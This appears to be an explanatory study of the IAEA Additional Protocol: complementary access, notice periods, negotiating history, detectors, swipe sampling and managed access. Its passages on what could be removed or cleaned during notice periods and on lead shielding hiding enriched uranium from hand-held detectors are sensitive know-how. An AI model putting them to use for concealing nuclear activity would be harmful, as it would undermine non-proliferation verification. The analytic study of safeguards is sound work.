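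The United States tried to narrow the test for its own territory. It told the IAEA that it expected questions to be judged strictly by whether the American declaration of civil nuclear activities was complete, correct and internally consistent. It also expected visits to help the IAEA detect undeclared work in states without nuclear weapons or improve safeguards at facilities there. These expectations make sense for a country that openly keeps a large military programme outside its declaration, but they do not limit the IAEA in a state that has promised to declare everything.

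It is unclear how small a doubt counts as "a question relating to the correctness and completeness" of the declaration. The better reading is that the IAEA needs something particular to the place, such as a report that conflicts with the declaration or a gap that the declaration does not explain, but not evidence of a violation. Read literally, the phrase might also cover an inspector's wish to know whether an entry is true. But the IAEA could then demand entry to every factory, and so verify the declaration systematically, which the opening of the same article forbids.

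### The state's chance to clarify

When the IAEA has a question or finds an inconsistency, Article 4.d requires it to give the state an opportunity to clarify the matter and help resolve it, normally before requesting access. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) describes the same order, in which the agency can raise questions about a declaration and then, if needed, gain access to locations.

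The IAEA can resolve many doubts at this stage. If an exporter typed 400 instead of 40, an invoice may be enough to show the error, and inspectors don't have to interrupt work at a factory. If the IAEA does go ahead with a visit, an evasive or changing answer may help it work out more precisely where to look.

Writing to the state about a warehouse first also warns whoever is using it. The operators of a workshop that has only made centrifuge parts could remove the machines before inspectors arrived, leaving little to find. Article 4.d therefore makes an exception, allowing the IAEA to request access before hearing the state if it considers that delay would prejudice the purpose of the visit. The IAEA makes this decision, and a state cannot insist on an exchange of letters first. Because the article sets no deadline for the state's reply, the exception is also the IAEA's main protection against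 a government that keeps delaying its answer.

The United States told the IAEA that it could foresee no circumstances in which the agency would need to skip this step on American territory. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee presents this as a statement about the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. The American protocol still contains the exception that allows the agency to skip the step.

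In an urgent case, the IAEA may use the exception to visit before the state has explained the question or inconsistency, but it may not draw a conclusion about it until the state has had an opportunity to respond. The IAEA only has to offer this opportunity, so a state cannot prevent a conclusion forever by staying silent.

The IAEA has more freedom at a nuclear site, where it can select a building to assure the absence of undeclared activities without first claiming that anything is wrong. The secretariat told Committee 24 that this purpose implicitly included resolving any questions that arose there. But if the agency raises a specific question about the building, the state can reasonably expect a chance to answer it under Article 4.d.

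### From a conflicting report to a request

Suppose a state declares a private workshop that made 20 centrifuge rotor tubes last year for a research project. The workshop holds no nuclear material and is not on a nuclear site. Another government then gives the IAEA shipping records showing that the workshop bought enough high-strength steel for about 400 tubes.

The records conflict with the scale of work that the state reported, and the conflict concerns a particular place. This is enough for an inconsistency, even though the records do not prove that the declaration is false. The same steel has other uses, including in aircraft. The IAEA checks whether the records look genuine and then asks the state to explain where the steel went.

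The state replies that the workshop also makes aircraft parts, and it encloses the workshop's sales invoices. If the invoices account for all the steel, the matter can end there. If they account for only half, the inconsistency is unresolved and the IAEA can request access to the workshop. Its written notice must give the reason, which here would be to find out what the workshop did with the rest of the steel.

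If new satellite images showed lorries removing machinery while the IAEA was waiting for the reply, the agency could decide that further delay would defeat the purpose of the visit and request access at once. It would still have to hear the state's explanation before drawing a conclusion about the missing steel.

If inspectors found the steel in a storeroom, that would resolve the inconsistency. If they found offcuts from hundreds of tubes but not the tubes themselves, the IAEA would have a new question about the completeness of the state's declaration, because the tubes might be in centrifuges at an undeclared location. If the IAEA learned of a building likely to house them, it could ask the state about that too and then specify the building as a location for access.

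## How much notice is given: 24 hours, two hours or less

Article 4.b of the Additional Protocol normally requires the IAEA to give a state at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. It also lets the agency ask for access at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, to any other place on a nuclear site where inspectors are already present for an inspection or a design check. Under Article 4.c, the notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the activities the inspectors plan to carry out.

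These are minimum periods. The IAEA can give a week's notice when surprise isn't needed, and a state can open a building sooner than it has to. Even on a site, 24 hours remains the default, because the two-hour period applies only "if the Agency so requests".

Kerr and Nikitin describe the two-hour rule as covering certain inspections of declared nuclear facilities. More precisely, the notice period depends on why the inspectors are at the site. If a team travels to a reactor site only to see a workshop beside the reactor, the state gets 24 hours' notice, but if the team is there for a routine inspection of the reactor, the state may get only two hours' notice of the workshop visit.

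The safeguards agreement has its own notice periods for inspections. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both model texts, which compare as follows:

| Legal basis | Kind of visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | Design check | One week |
| Safeguards agreement | Ad hoc inspection of a state's first inventory of nuclear material, or of changes since | One week |
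| Safeguards agreement | Ad hoc inspection of material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
| Safeguards agreement | Routine inspection of plants (other than reactors) and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Safeguards agreement | Other routine inspections, including at reactors | One week |
| Safeguards agreement | Unannounced share of routine inspections | None |
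| Safeguards agreement | Special inspection | As promptly as possible after consultation |
| Additional Protocol | Complementary access in general | 24 hours |
| Additional Protocol | Any place on a site, during a design check or an ad hoc or routine inspection there | Two hours, if the IAEA asks |
| Additional Protocol | The same, in exceptional circumstances | Less than two hours |

Because a reactor inspection is announced a week ahead, a request under the two-hour rule to see another building is only partly a surprise. The operator already knows that inspectors are coming, and only the choice of building is new. An unannounced inspection would remove that warning. The IAEA may make some routine inspections unannounced, choosing them by random sampling, but where practicable it must tell the state in which general periods to expect them. Neither the protocol nor the negotiating record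 covers a request to see another building during an unannounced inspection. Rosenthal and colleagues think the two-hour rule could be assumed to apply.

How often the IAEA can use the shorter period depends on how often its inspectors are on a site anyway. The IAEA counted more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, an average of between two and three per place. Facilities with little nuclear material see inspectors less often, because the model safeguards agreement allows only one routine inspection a year at those with five effective kilograms or less.

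### How the negotiators settled on the numbers

The secretariat's first three drafts required no notice to visit a place on a site if inspectors asked during an inspection or design check. Everywhere else, they required 24 hours. With no notice required on sites, inspectors in Iraq could have gone straight from an inspected building to the secret work next door.

The objections were mostly practical. Many buildings on a nuclear site hold no nuclear material, and the officials escorting the inspectors may not have access to them. In July 1996 the secretariat told Committee 24 that it would be unreasonable to wait 24 hours to see what was behind a door in a control room, but accepted that a state might reasonably want some notice before opening a neighbouring building not in daily use. Belgium thought 24 hours absolutely essential in all cases, to avoid confusion. Japan, Egypt and Germany also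 proposed 24 hours for every location, and Argentina warned that getting into private property might take longer.

In October Algeria asked for longer notice, at least 36 hours everywhere, and Egypt and Syria asked for 48. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that these states' wording would have ruled out the unannounced inspections that their own safeguards agreements already provided for. New Zealand, the United States, Finland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria opposed even a 24-hour rule on sites. The Netherlands could accept a short wait if inspectors did not have to leave the premises. The secretariat then explained that by "no notice" it had meant short notice, and that it had successfully used a maximum of two hours in field trials.

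In January 1997 Germany drafted the compromise, which kept 24 hours' notice as the general rule but let the IAEA shorten it on a site to "two hours or even less". Most delegations that spoke supported this, although many preferred Australia's amendment, which made two hours the minimum. The United States argued that the shorter period was not new, because the IAEA already gave about two hours' notice of its unannounced inspections.

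The United Kingdom was concerned that if the IAEA had to give reasons for access, a state might delay it by disputing them until the notice period had passed. Under the final text, entry does not depend on the state's approval of the reasons, and objecting to them does not pause the notice period.

Brazil and Chile still doubted that 24 hours was enough, Chile particularly for places outside the government's direct control. The secretariat promised to apply the rules flexibly and to accept best efforts where there were real obstacles, but it insisted on the authority to act quickly. It reported that in 34 of 35 cases in the field trials, inspectors already at a location got into other places on the site within 15 minutes.

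That result is good evidence that arranging keys and escorts is a smaller problem than delegations feared. It is weaker evidence about a state with something to hide, because a government that agrees to host a trial has good reason to make it go well.

Syria and Saudi Arabia made a last attempt to extend the notice period to 48 or even 72 hours, arguing that entry procedures for inspectors and their equipment differ between countries. The chairman refused to reopen the question because the safeguards agreement already set a 24-hour period for some inspections. A 72-hour rule could have required three days' notice to visit a uranium mine, compared with one day for a plutonium plant.

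### What counts as exceptional

The chairman's draft allowed the IAEA to visit without any advance notice in exceptional circumstances. Japan accepted this on the understanding that such circumstances meant something like "hot pursuit", or a clear and present danger such as had existed in Iraq. It also proposed the softer wording used in the final text, that notice "may be less than two hours". South Korea wanted the exception to be interpreted very strictly.

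The secretariat said it could not define the phrase exhaustively. It was willing to accept Japan's understanding but found "hot pursuit" too dramatic. It also wanted the phrase to cover cases in which an inspector sees something they do not understand and asks for an explanation and access.

These two readings differ greatly, because a chase would be rare, while an inspector might see something puzzling on any ordinary visit. If every puzzle counted as exceptional, the two-hour minimum would mean very little. A sensible middle reading would require some sign that evidence could be gone in two hours, such as people carrying equipment out of the building. But the protocol contains no such test, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA alone decides when circumstances are exceptional. A state that disagrees has to grant access first and complain to the Board afterwards.

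The IAEA must give notice in writing even in urgent cases, because Article 4.c makes no exception for them. An inspector could presumably hand over a one-page notice on arrival.

The exception also applies only to the site the inspectors are already visiting, so the name "hot pursuit" is misleading. If inspectors see a lorry leave a reactor site and drive to a warehouse across town, they must give the state at least 24 hours' notice before entering the warehouse, however suspicious the lorry looked, because the warehouse is a separate location.

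### Approved inspectors, visas and escorts

Short notice is useful only if the IAEA has inspectors who can enter the country at once. Under the safeguards agreement, the director general proposes each inspector to the state by name, and the state has 30 days to reply. The IAEA cannot designate the inspector until the state accepts, so a state can delay the designation by not answering.

Under Article 11 of the protocol, a state's silence now counts as acceptance of an inspector rather than refusal. After the Board approves an official as an inspector, the director general notifies the state, and the designation takes effect unless the state objects within three months. The secretariat had proposed two months. The state cannot delay the designation by claiming that the letter never came, because the protocol treats it as received seven days after the IAEA sends it by registered mail. Even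 after the designation takes effect, the state can ask the IAEA to withdraw the inspector.

Article 12 gives the state one month from the IAEA's request to issue any visa a designated inspector needs. The visa must allow multiple entries if the inspector requires them, be valid for at least a year and be renewable while the inspector remains designated. Under the safeguards agreement, states should grant visas "as quickly as possible", but there is no fixed deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar deadline of 30 days, but it runs from when the state acknowledges the list of inspectors, and no separate request is needed for each visa.

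In the slowest case, a new inspector would need more than four months to complete both steps: seven days for the letter, three months for objections and a month for the visa. The IAEA therefore has to keep a group of inspectors with valid papers for each country before it plans any particular visit.

Under Article 4.e, visits take place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so the wait can be much longer than the notice period. If the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice at 3 p.m. on a Friday and the location is closed at weekends, inspectors may have to wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, 66 hours later. The IAEA can avoid this by giving notice earlier in the week.

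The state may send representatives to accompany the inspectors, as long as they do not delay or impede the inspectors' work. The Netherlands worried that two hours or less might be too short to arrange an escort. Under Article 4.f, the inspectors do not have to wait if the state's representative has not arrived when the notice period ends. A state with remote sites can prepare by making sure someone nearby knows the buildings and has the keys.

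Inspectors also need to be able to consult their headquarters within these time limits. Article 14 requires the state to permit and protect free official communications between inspectors and the IAEA's headquarters or regional offices. After consulting the state, the agency may use satellite links and other internationally established systems that are not in use in the country. The secretariat's draft would also have let the agency install its own systems. Communications must take account of the need to protect commercial secrets and sensitive design information, but the state has no right to read inspectors' messages before they are sent.

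### An unexplained building during a routine inspection

Suppose two inspectors arrive at a research reactor on a Tuesday for a routine inspection, which the IAEA announced a week earlier. At 10 a.m. one of them notices a windowless building about 200 metres away, with heavy power cables and a new ventilation stack. The building is inside the site boundary, but the inspection covers only the agreed strategic points in the reactor.

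The inspector asks the state's escort about the building, and the escort says it stores spare pumps. The inspector then calls Vienna, where a colleague finds the same description in the state's declaration. The explanation is possible, but a pump store doesn't obviously need so much power or ventilation.

At 11 a.m. the inspectors hand the escort a written notice requesting access to a building in two hours. They want to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities there, and they plan to make visual observations, measure radiation and take environmental samples.

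The state must let the inspectors in by 1 p.m. Until then, it can find the key, bring in someone who knows the building and check for hazards while the inspectors continue their work at the reactor. If the site manager already has the key, everyone could be inside by 11.15, as in nearly all of the field trials.

If workers start loading crates onto a lorry after the IAEA has given notice, the IAEA can decide that the circumstances have become exceptional. It then gives a new written notice with a shorter period, and the state has to open the building sooner.

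If the inspector had instead first noticed the building at 4 p.m. and the site closed at 5, two hours' notice would run past the end of the working day, and the state could insist on waiting until the next morning. The building's users would then have all night to clear it. The IAEA could avoid that only if the state agreed to a late visit or exceptional circumstances justified going in before 5.

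If the building stood just outside the site boundary, the two-hour rule would not apply. The IAEA would need a question or inconsistency to resolve and would have to give at least 24 hours' notice, normally after hearing the state's explanation.

### What a state could remove or clean in that time

In two hours, people in the building could shred papers, delete computer files and carry out small items such as a few centrifuge rotors or a flask of solution. A prepared team might unbolt some laboratory equipment and wheel it away. They could not dismantle a thickly shielded hot cell or a large set of working centrifuges with its pipes and power supplies. A hurried removal may leave signs such as cut pipes, empty mountings and clean patches on a dusty floor.

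Inspectors already on the site may see some of this. But the protocol does not entitle them to guard the doors or search vehicles during the notice period, so a good deal could be taken out through a back entrance without their noticing.

With 24 hours' notice, a crew with a crane and several lorries could empty a small workshop, including its heavy machine tools, and perhaps repaint the floor, but it could not remove a large enrichment plant. For facilities between those sizes, much depends on preparation. A team that has rehearsed and has somewhere to take the equipment could remove far more than one that still has to arrange transport.

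Cleaning is less reliable than removal where people have handled nuclear material, because tiny particles can remain afterwards and give inspectors reason to ask questions even if the room is empty. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at each of three undeclared places in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where it carried out complementary access in 2019 and 2020.

The notice rules are weakest for a workshop that has made only centrifuge parts, because evidence there is easiest to remove. The workshop may hold no particles of nuclear material, and people can move everything else. Unless it is on a nuclear site, its owner also gets at least a day's warning, and often much more if the IAEA has first asked the state for an explanation.

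A two-hour rule for every location would have protected that evidence better, but many governments could not have carried it out lawfully. An official may need to find the owner of a private workshop, ask for consent and, if the owner refuses, get a warrant. American rules give the owner four hours to consent, so that this step fits within the 24 hours. That is probably close to the shortest notice most states could have accepted for places off nuclear sites.

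The IAEA can make the 24 hours less useful to someone hiding evidence by ordering satellite images of the site for the hours after it gives notice. If the images showed a line of lorries outside a supposedly disused workshop, the IAEA would have a new question to ask, even if the inspectors found the building empty the next morning.

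## What inspectors may do on arrival: observation, sampling and radiation detection

Inspectors may carry out only the activities that Article 6 of the Additional Protocol lists for the kind of place they are visiting. For every kind of place, these include looking around, taking environmental samples and using radiation detectors. At a location specified by the IAEA, however, inspectors must take environmental samples first and may carry out the other listed activities only if the results do not resolve the IAEA's question.

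| Activity | Sites and decommissioned facilities | Other declared locations with nuclear material or ore | Declared locations without nuclear material | Locations specified by the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before anything else |
| Visual observation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the samples leave the question open |
| Radiation detection and measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the samples leave the question open |
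| Seals and other tamper-indicating devices | Yes, of types named in the subsidiary arrangements | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Item counting of nuclear material | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Non-destructive measurement and sampling | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Examination of records | Not listed | Quantities, origin and disposition of the material | Production and shipping records relevant to safeguards | Not listed |
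| Other objective measures | With the Board's agreement, after consulting the state | The same | The same | With the state's agreement, after samples |

The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), an unofficial text of the protocol for thirteen European states and Euratom, has the same list. The main difference is that the IAEA must also consult Euratom before using a new measure at a site, a decommissioned facility or a place with nuclear material.

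At a uranium store, inspectors may count the drums, measure their contents without opening them, take a sample of the material and check records of its origin and destination. On a nuclear site, the safeguards agreement already provides for this accounting, so the protocol adds only tools for finding anything unreported. In a factory without nuclear material, inspectors may examine production and shipping records instead of material accounts. At the workshop that declared 20 centrifuge tubes but bought steel for 400, those records could show how many tubes it made and who received them.

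The list has some awkward gaps. On a site, inspectors may seal a door or a cabinet and check on a later visit whether anyone has opened it, but they have no such right in a private factory. They cannot demand records at a location the state never declared, and the article never entitles them to interview staff.

### Comparing a building with its declaration

For a building on a site, inspectors start with a map and the state's description of the building's use and, where they are not obvious from that use, its contents. They can check whether the building is where the map shows it and about the right size, and then whether the equipment inside fits the declared use. A pump store, for example, should contain pumps and should not need thick concrete walls or a row of filtered exhausts.

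For a factory making specialised equipment, the declaration gives the scale of operations. Inspectors can compare this with the number of machines and the stocks of raw material and finished parts.

Visual observation can answer an inspector's question immediately, but only if the inspector recognises the equipment. A machine that winds carbon fibre, for example, can make fishing rods or centrifuge rotors. A photograph would let a specialist in Vienna assess such a machine and would give later inspectors a record for comparison.

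Article 6 does not mention photographs, but the IAEA evidently expects to take them, since its planned toolkit for complementary access included several cameras, some of them infrared and combined with a range-meter. The kit was also to include an electronic pen for notes and a foot-mounted positioning unit to record where the inspector walked.

Photography may count as visual observation, for which inspectors need no further permission, or as one of the "other objective measures" that the Board must agree to. Rosenthal and colleagues find it unclear whether existing techniques need that agreement if Article 6 does not name them. The first reading is more natural for an ordinary camera, which records only what the inspector was entitled to see. It fits an infrared camera less well, because the camera records heat that an inspector cannot see. On either reading, the state may ask for limits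 on photography under the managed access rules.

### What a hand-held detector can identify

IAEA inspectors commonly carry the HM-5, a gamma-ray detector made specially for the agency (Bland, 2020, *Technical Basis for the International Export of Handheld Spectroscopy Detectors*). Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. When a ray strikes the HM-5's sodium iodide crystal, the crystal gives off a flash of light whose brightness depends on the energy the ray deposits. The detector counts the flashes at each energy, plots them as a spectrum and matches the peaks with a library of known isotopes.

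*IdentiFINDER Laboratory Exercise* (Weinmann-Smith, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, teaches users to first measure the natural background somewhere with little radiation and then walk around with the instrument in search mode. Its light, beeper and vibrator become more active near a source. The user then holds the instrument against the suspect object for a longer measurement.

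To test for uranium or plutonium, the software subtracts the background and divides the remaining signal by three times its statistical uncertainty. If 300 counts remain with an uncertainty of 50, the ratio is 300/150, or 2. The instrument reports a match if the ratio exceeds the threshold. A longer measurement usually raises the ratio, because the signal grows faster than its uncertainty.

The HM-5 can also estimate enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the uranium. Bland lists four categories it can tell apart: depleted uranium at about 0.2%, natural uranium at 0.7%, low-enriched uranium between 0.7% and 20%, and highly enriched uranium above 20%. The estimate relies on a peak at an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A container wall weakens that peak, so the user has to enter the wall's thickness, and an error there makes the estimate wrong.

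The instrument can also mistake a harmless source for nuclear material. Holmium-166m, for example, has a peak close to that of uranium-235. A more ordinary source of confusion is caesium-137, which has many industrial uses and emits gamma rays of 662 keV. Some of them bounce off nearby metal and lose energy. Weinmann-Smith gives the formula, in which E is the original energy in keV and θ is the angle through which the ray turns:

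E′ = E / (1 + (E/511)(1 − cos θ))

When a 662 keV gamma ray from caesium scatters straight back, its energy falls to 662 / (1 + 2 × 662/511), or about 184 keV. A sodium iodide detector cannot separate this from the uranium-235 peak, which is only 2 keV away, so a caesium source in front of an iron plate can look like uranium-235. A germanium detector produces much sharper peaks and can resolve most such doubts.

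### What shielding hides

The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* notes that lead and other dense materials weaken gamma rays. By standard attenuation figures, five millimetres of lead stop about 99.9% of the 186 keV gamma rays that enriched uranium emits, so a modest lead box could hide a piece of it from an inspector standing next to the box.

Plutonium also emits neutrons, which pass through lead much more easily than gamma rays do. The HM-5 has no neutron detector, although some commercial versions of the instrument have one. A neutron detector would count as a radiation detection device, so inspectors could bring one without new approval.

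Inspectors can see a lead box even when it shields its contents from their detector. Finding one in a building declared as an office would give them reason to question the state, regardless of the detector reading. Distance and background radiation also limit what the detector can pick out, and in a laboratory with many radioactive sources, stronger ones may mask a weak one.

The IAEA has finished developing the hardware for a successor to its hand-held detector and has awarded a production contract, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). No successor will detect material that has been removed from the building unless a substantial residue remains. Traces on a dusty surface are far too weakly radioactive for a hand-held instrument to register, so inspectors need a cotton cloth to collect them.

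### Taking a swipe sample

Indoors, inspectors mostly collect environmental samples by wiping dust from surfaces. This works because every nuclear process releases a little material, however well the operator seals it. The idea came from Iraq, where inspectors could not collect conventional samples from a nuclear facility destroyed by bombing, so they wiped damaged equipment with cotton towels. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* recounts that the towels carried uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched.

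Staff at the IAEA's Environmental Sample Laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, pack the sampling kits in a clean room. Each kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, zip-lock bags and six to ten swipes, which are cotton cloths measuring 10 by 10 centimetres.

The inspector opens the sealed package only at the place to be sampled, puts on the gloves and wipes the chosen surfaces. Ledges, the tops of ventilation ducts and the undersides of benches are good choices because cleaners tend to miss them. The inspector puts each used swipe in its own bag, then seals the bags in an outer bag that stays closed until it reaches the laboratory.

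These precautions matter because a single stray particle could lead to a false accusation. An inspector who visited an enrichment plant the day before might still have uranium dust on a sleeve. Fresh gloves and unopened cloths reduce that risk but cannot remove it, so finding several particles on different surfaces is much stronger evidence than finding one.

A state may also want a way to challenge the result. In January 1997 Algeria proposed taking three samples each time: one for the IAEA, one for the state to analyse itself, and a control in case of contamination or disagreement. The secretariat replied that this was already its procedure, and the chairman of Committee 24 left such details out of the protocol. Article 6 gives states no express right to a duplicate sample, so they rely on established practice to get one.

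Brazil had wanted to go further and let a state appoint a representative to follow the analysis of samples from its territory. The secretariat doubted that this was feasible, and nobody raised the proposal again. It would also have been hard to reconcile with anonymous testing, since laboratory staff who met an observer from Brazil could guess where the sample came from.

### From the cloth to a single particle

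At Seibersdorf, staff screen each swipe for radioactivity and for its main elements. They replace its labels with a code that conceals the country and location, then send it to other laboratories. In 2025 the IAEA's network had 26 qualified laboratories, counting those for both environmental and nuclear material samples, including some in the United States, Russia and China. The IAEA mixes in control samples whose composition it knows, without telling the laboratories which they are.

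Laboratories can analyse a swipe in two ways. Bulk analysis, the more sensitive method, measures all the material on the cloth together and gives an average. Particle analysis examines specks of dust one at a time, and the IAEA always has it done, according to its *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

Suppose a swipe holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90%. The average is (1,000 × 0.7 + 90) / 1,001, or about 0.8% uranium-235. Bulk analysis would show enrichment only slightly above the natural 0.7%, while particle analysis could find the one particle of weapon-usable uranium.

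A common instrument for this work is the large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer. It fires a beam of ions at the dust to knock charged atoms off the surface, then uses a magnet to sort them by mass. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* describes a two-step analysis at the European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe. The instrument first scans the sample to locate uranium particles among millions of dust grains and estimate their enrichment. A finer beam then measures all the uranium isotopes in selected particles, each about a micrometre across.

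A uranium oxide particle of that size weighs about five trillionths of a gram. The IAEA says its methods can detect less than one trillionth of a gram, so even smaller particles can be enough for detection.

Particles that lie close together can cause errors. If the beam hits a natural uranium particle and a 90% enriched one of equal size at the same time, the measured enrichment is about 45%, which no particle in the sample has. *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles* (2025) addresses this by combining the spectrometer with micromanipulation, in which an operator moves individual particles under an electron microscope.

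### What the isotopes reveal

| Finding in a particle | What it suggests | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7% uranium-235 | Natural uranium | Ore, or uranium in local soil |
| About 0.2% uranium-235 | Waste from enrichment | Depleted uranium in shielding or counterweights |
| Between 0.7% and 20% | Low-enriched uranium | Declared reactor fuel |
| Above 20% | Highly enriched uranium | Fuel from a declared research reactor |
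| Uranium-236 | Uranium that has been in a reactor | Recycled fuel from abroad |
| Plutonium | Irradiated uranium, perhaps reprocessed | A declared laboratory nearby |

Several particles together are more informative than any one of them. An enrichment plant splits uranium into an enriched stream and a depleted one, so finding both kinds of particle in a room, along with a range of enrichment levels between them, suggests that someone enriched uranium there. If only one kind is present, the room may have held a container from elsewhere.

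Some laboratories can also estimate a particle's age. Uranium decays at a known rate into other elements, which chemical purification removes, so the amount of these elements in a particle indicates when the uranium was last purified. In 2025 the IAEA and its partner laboratories were still developing this technique for uranium particles. It could help test a claim that contamination dates from an old, declared programme.

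Isotope ratios do not show when a particle reached the building. It could have arrived on second-hand equipment or on a visitor's shoes. The state therefore gets a chance to explain the particle, and these discussions can last far longer than the laboratory analysis. The IAEA spent years in high-level meetings and consultations seeking explanations from Iran for the particles found at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad.

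Thorough demolition can make the method ineffective. Lavisan-Shian, another location in Iran, was extensively sanitised and levelled in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA (2025) judged that a complementary access visit there would have had "no verification value".

### How long the results take

Several weeks or months can pass between a visit and a firm result. Samples are first shipped to Austria, screened, coded and sent to a partner laboratory, where they are prepared and queued for measurement. The Karlsruhe laboratory can carry out both steps of its particle measurement within 24 hours of instrument time. IAEA analysts then have to compare the laboratories' findings with the state's declaration.

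Laboratory capacity is also limited. The network analyses a little over 400 environmental samples a year, and Karlsruhe aims for about 100 analyses with its large spectrometer. The IAEA could prioritise an urgent sample, but other samples would then wait longer. Automated overnight measurement, demonstrated with the 2025 method, would let laboratories use the instrument when it might otherwise be idle, but it would not shorten the samples' journey to Austria.

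### Samples first at places the IAEA specifies

For most visits, the wait for sample results does little harm because inspectors look around and use their detectors on the same day. At a location specified by the IAEA under Article 5.c, inspectors may collect samples but must wait for the results before doing anything more. They may use visual observation and radiation detectors only "in the event the results do not resolve the question or inconsistency".

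The rule spares an innocent owner a search, because two inspectors taking samples with cotton cloths intrude less than a team examining every machine. South Korea proposed an even tighter rule, under which sampling away from sites and declared material would require a question arising from the state's own information and from complementary access. The secretariat objected that this would exclude public sources, and no other delegation supported the proposal.

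Starting with samples makes sense where someone has processed uranium, because cleaning the building afterwards cannot alter the swipes already collected. It is a serious mistake where someone has only made centrifuge parts. The samples will contain no uranium, and the inspectors will have to leave without examining the evidence that matters, which is on the workshop floor.

The article does not explain how inspectors are to take samples indoors without looking. They have to see the surface they are wiping, and nothing requires them to disregard rotor tubes beside it. The sensible reading is that they may notice what is in front of them but may not tour the building, open cabinets or make a systematic record. The state and the IAEA could still disagree over which rooms the inspectors need to enter to take useful samples.

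### Fifty days between two visits

Suppose the IAEA suspects that an undeclared warehouse holds the missing centrifuge tubes from the workshop. It has asked the state for an explanation and found the answer unconvincing. On Monday 1 March it gives 24 hours' notice, and on Tuesday two inspectors take swipe samples from benches, door frames and a ventilation duct, but do not use their radiation detector.

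If shipment to Seibersdorf takes one week, screening and coding another, analysis at the partner laboratories four, and evaluation one more, the results arrive on 20 April. They show only natural uranium at the level normal for local dust.

The IAEA still does not know where the tubes are, so its question is unresolved. It gives another 24 hours' notice, and the inspectors return to look around on 21 April, 50 days after their first visit. If the state had declared the building as a centrifuge workshop, the inspectors could have done everything on 2 March, including checking the shipping records.

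The owner has had seven weeks to move the tubes, and the inspectors had no right to seal the doors in the meantime. Satellite images might show lorries leaving but not their cargo.

The IAEA should mention equipment as well as material in its first notice whenever it suspects both. If it asked only whether anyone had handled uranium in the warehouse, the state could argue that clean samples had resolved the matter and that no second visit was due, even though the samples could not show where the tubes were.

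A state with nothing to hide can shorten the process by letting inspectors look around on the first day, since the protocol does not prevent it from granting more than Article 6 requires. If the state refuses, the IAEA needs some results before it goes further, but it may be able to act on early ones because the article does not require it to wait for every laboratory.

### How the IAEA may introduce a new technique

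Article 6 allows "other objective measures" because the negotiators knew that inspectors would someday want tools that did not yet exist. Before inspectors can use a new measure at declared locations and decommissioned facilities, the secretariat must show that it is technically feasible, obtain the Board's agreement to its use and consult the state, though it does not need the state's consent.

The safeguards agreement already let inspectors use other objective methods of proven feasibility, and the secretariat wanted the same rule for the protocol. Many governments found the phrase too vague for visits to places that nuclear inspectors had never visited. After the July 1996 meetings, Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain each proposed that new measures should require agreement between the IAEA and the state concerned, which would in effect have given every state a veto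 over their use on its own territory.

Their reasons varied. Slovakia worried that new equipment might harm public health, the environment or property. Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that states would not trust results from unfamiliar techniques. Syria and Brazil thought that domestic law might forbid some technologies.

Austria, Greece, New Zealand, Sweden, Turkey, Denmark and the United States opposed the veto. Germany found it unacceptable for the IAEA to use a measure in some states but not others, so it proposed Board approval instead. The secretariat also preferred Board approval to separate agreements. Belgium feared that the Board might make a decision affecting it while it had no seat, and Germany answered that the Board's rules let every state contribute to the discussion.

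The United States did not want Board approval either. It pointed out that the Board had approved new technologies only twice under the existing safeguards agreements. Greece thought the procedure would burden the Board with technical details, and New Zealand warned of delay.

In January 1997 Germany clarified that the Board would agree to a technique in general, not to each use of it, and that "agreed" would mean "reviewed without objection". This made the compromise easier to accept. The United States had already given the same meaning for "agreed", and no state disputed it. Belgium secured a requirement to consult each state. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board need not take a formal decision.

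The opponents of a veto had the better case. A government hiding a laboratory would refuse the technique most likely to find it, and its refusal would look the same as one based on a sincere concern about safety. Consultation lets an honest government learn how a device works and point out a hazard. The compromise still has a weakness, because the record does not make clear what happens if a Board member objects. The Board could presumably vote, but a determined minority might delay a useful technique for years.

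States kept their veto over new measures at locations specified by the IAEA. Germany suggested that such measures should need the agreement of the state but not of the Board, and the committee accepted this. For example, the IAEA might want to use ground-penetrating radar to look for a buried room. After a single review by the Board, it could use the radar on any nuclear site in a state with a protocol, once it had consulted that state. At an undeclared warehouse, it could use the radar only if samples had been inconclusive and the state consented.

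## How managed access protects sensitive information

Managed access lets a state protect its secrets during a complementary access visit without keeping the inspectors out. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state may request it on any of these grounds:

- to prevent the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, meaning knowledge that would help someone make nuclear weapons
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements, such as guarding a site against theft
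- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information

The IAEA and the state must then make arrangements for the visit. These must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that there are no undeclared nuclear material or activities at the location, including resolving any question or inconsistency.

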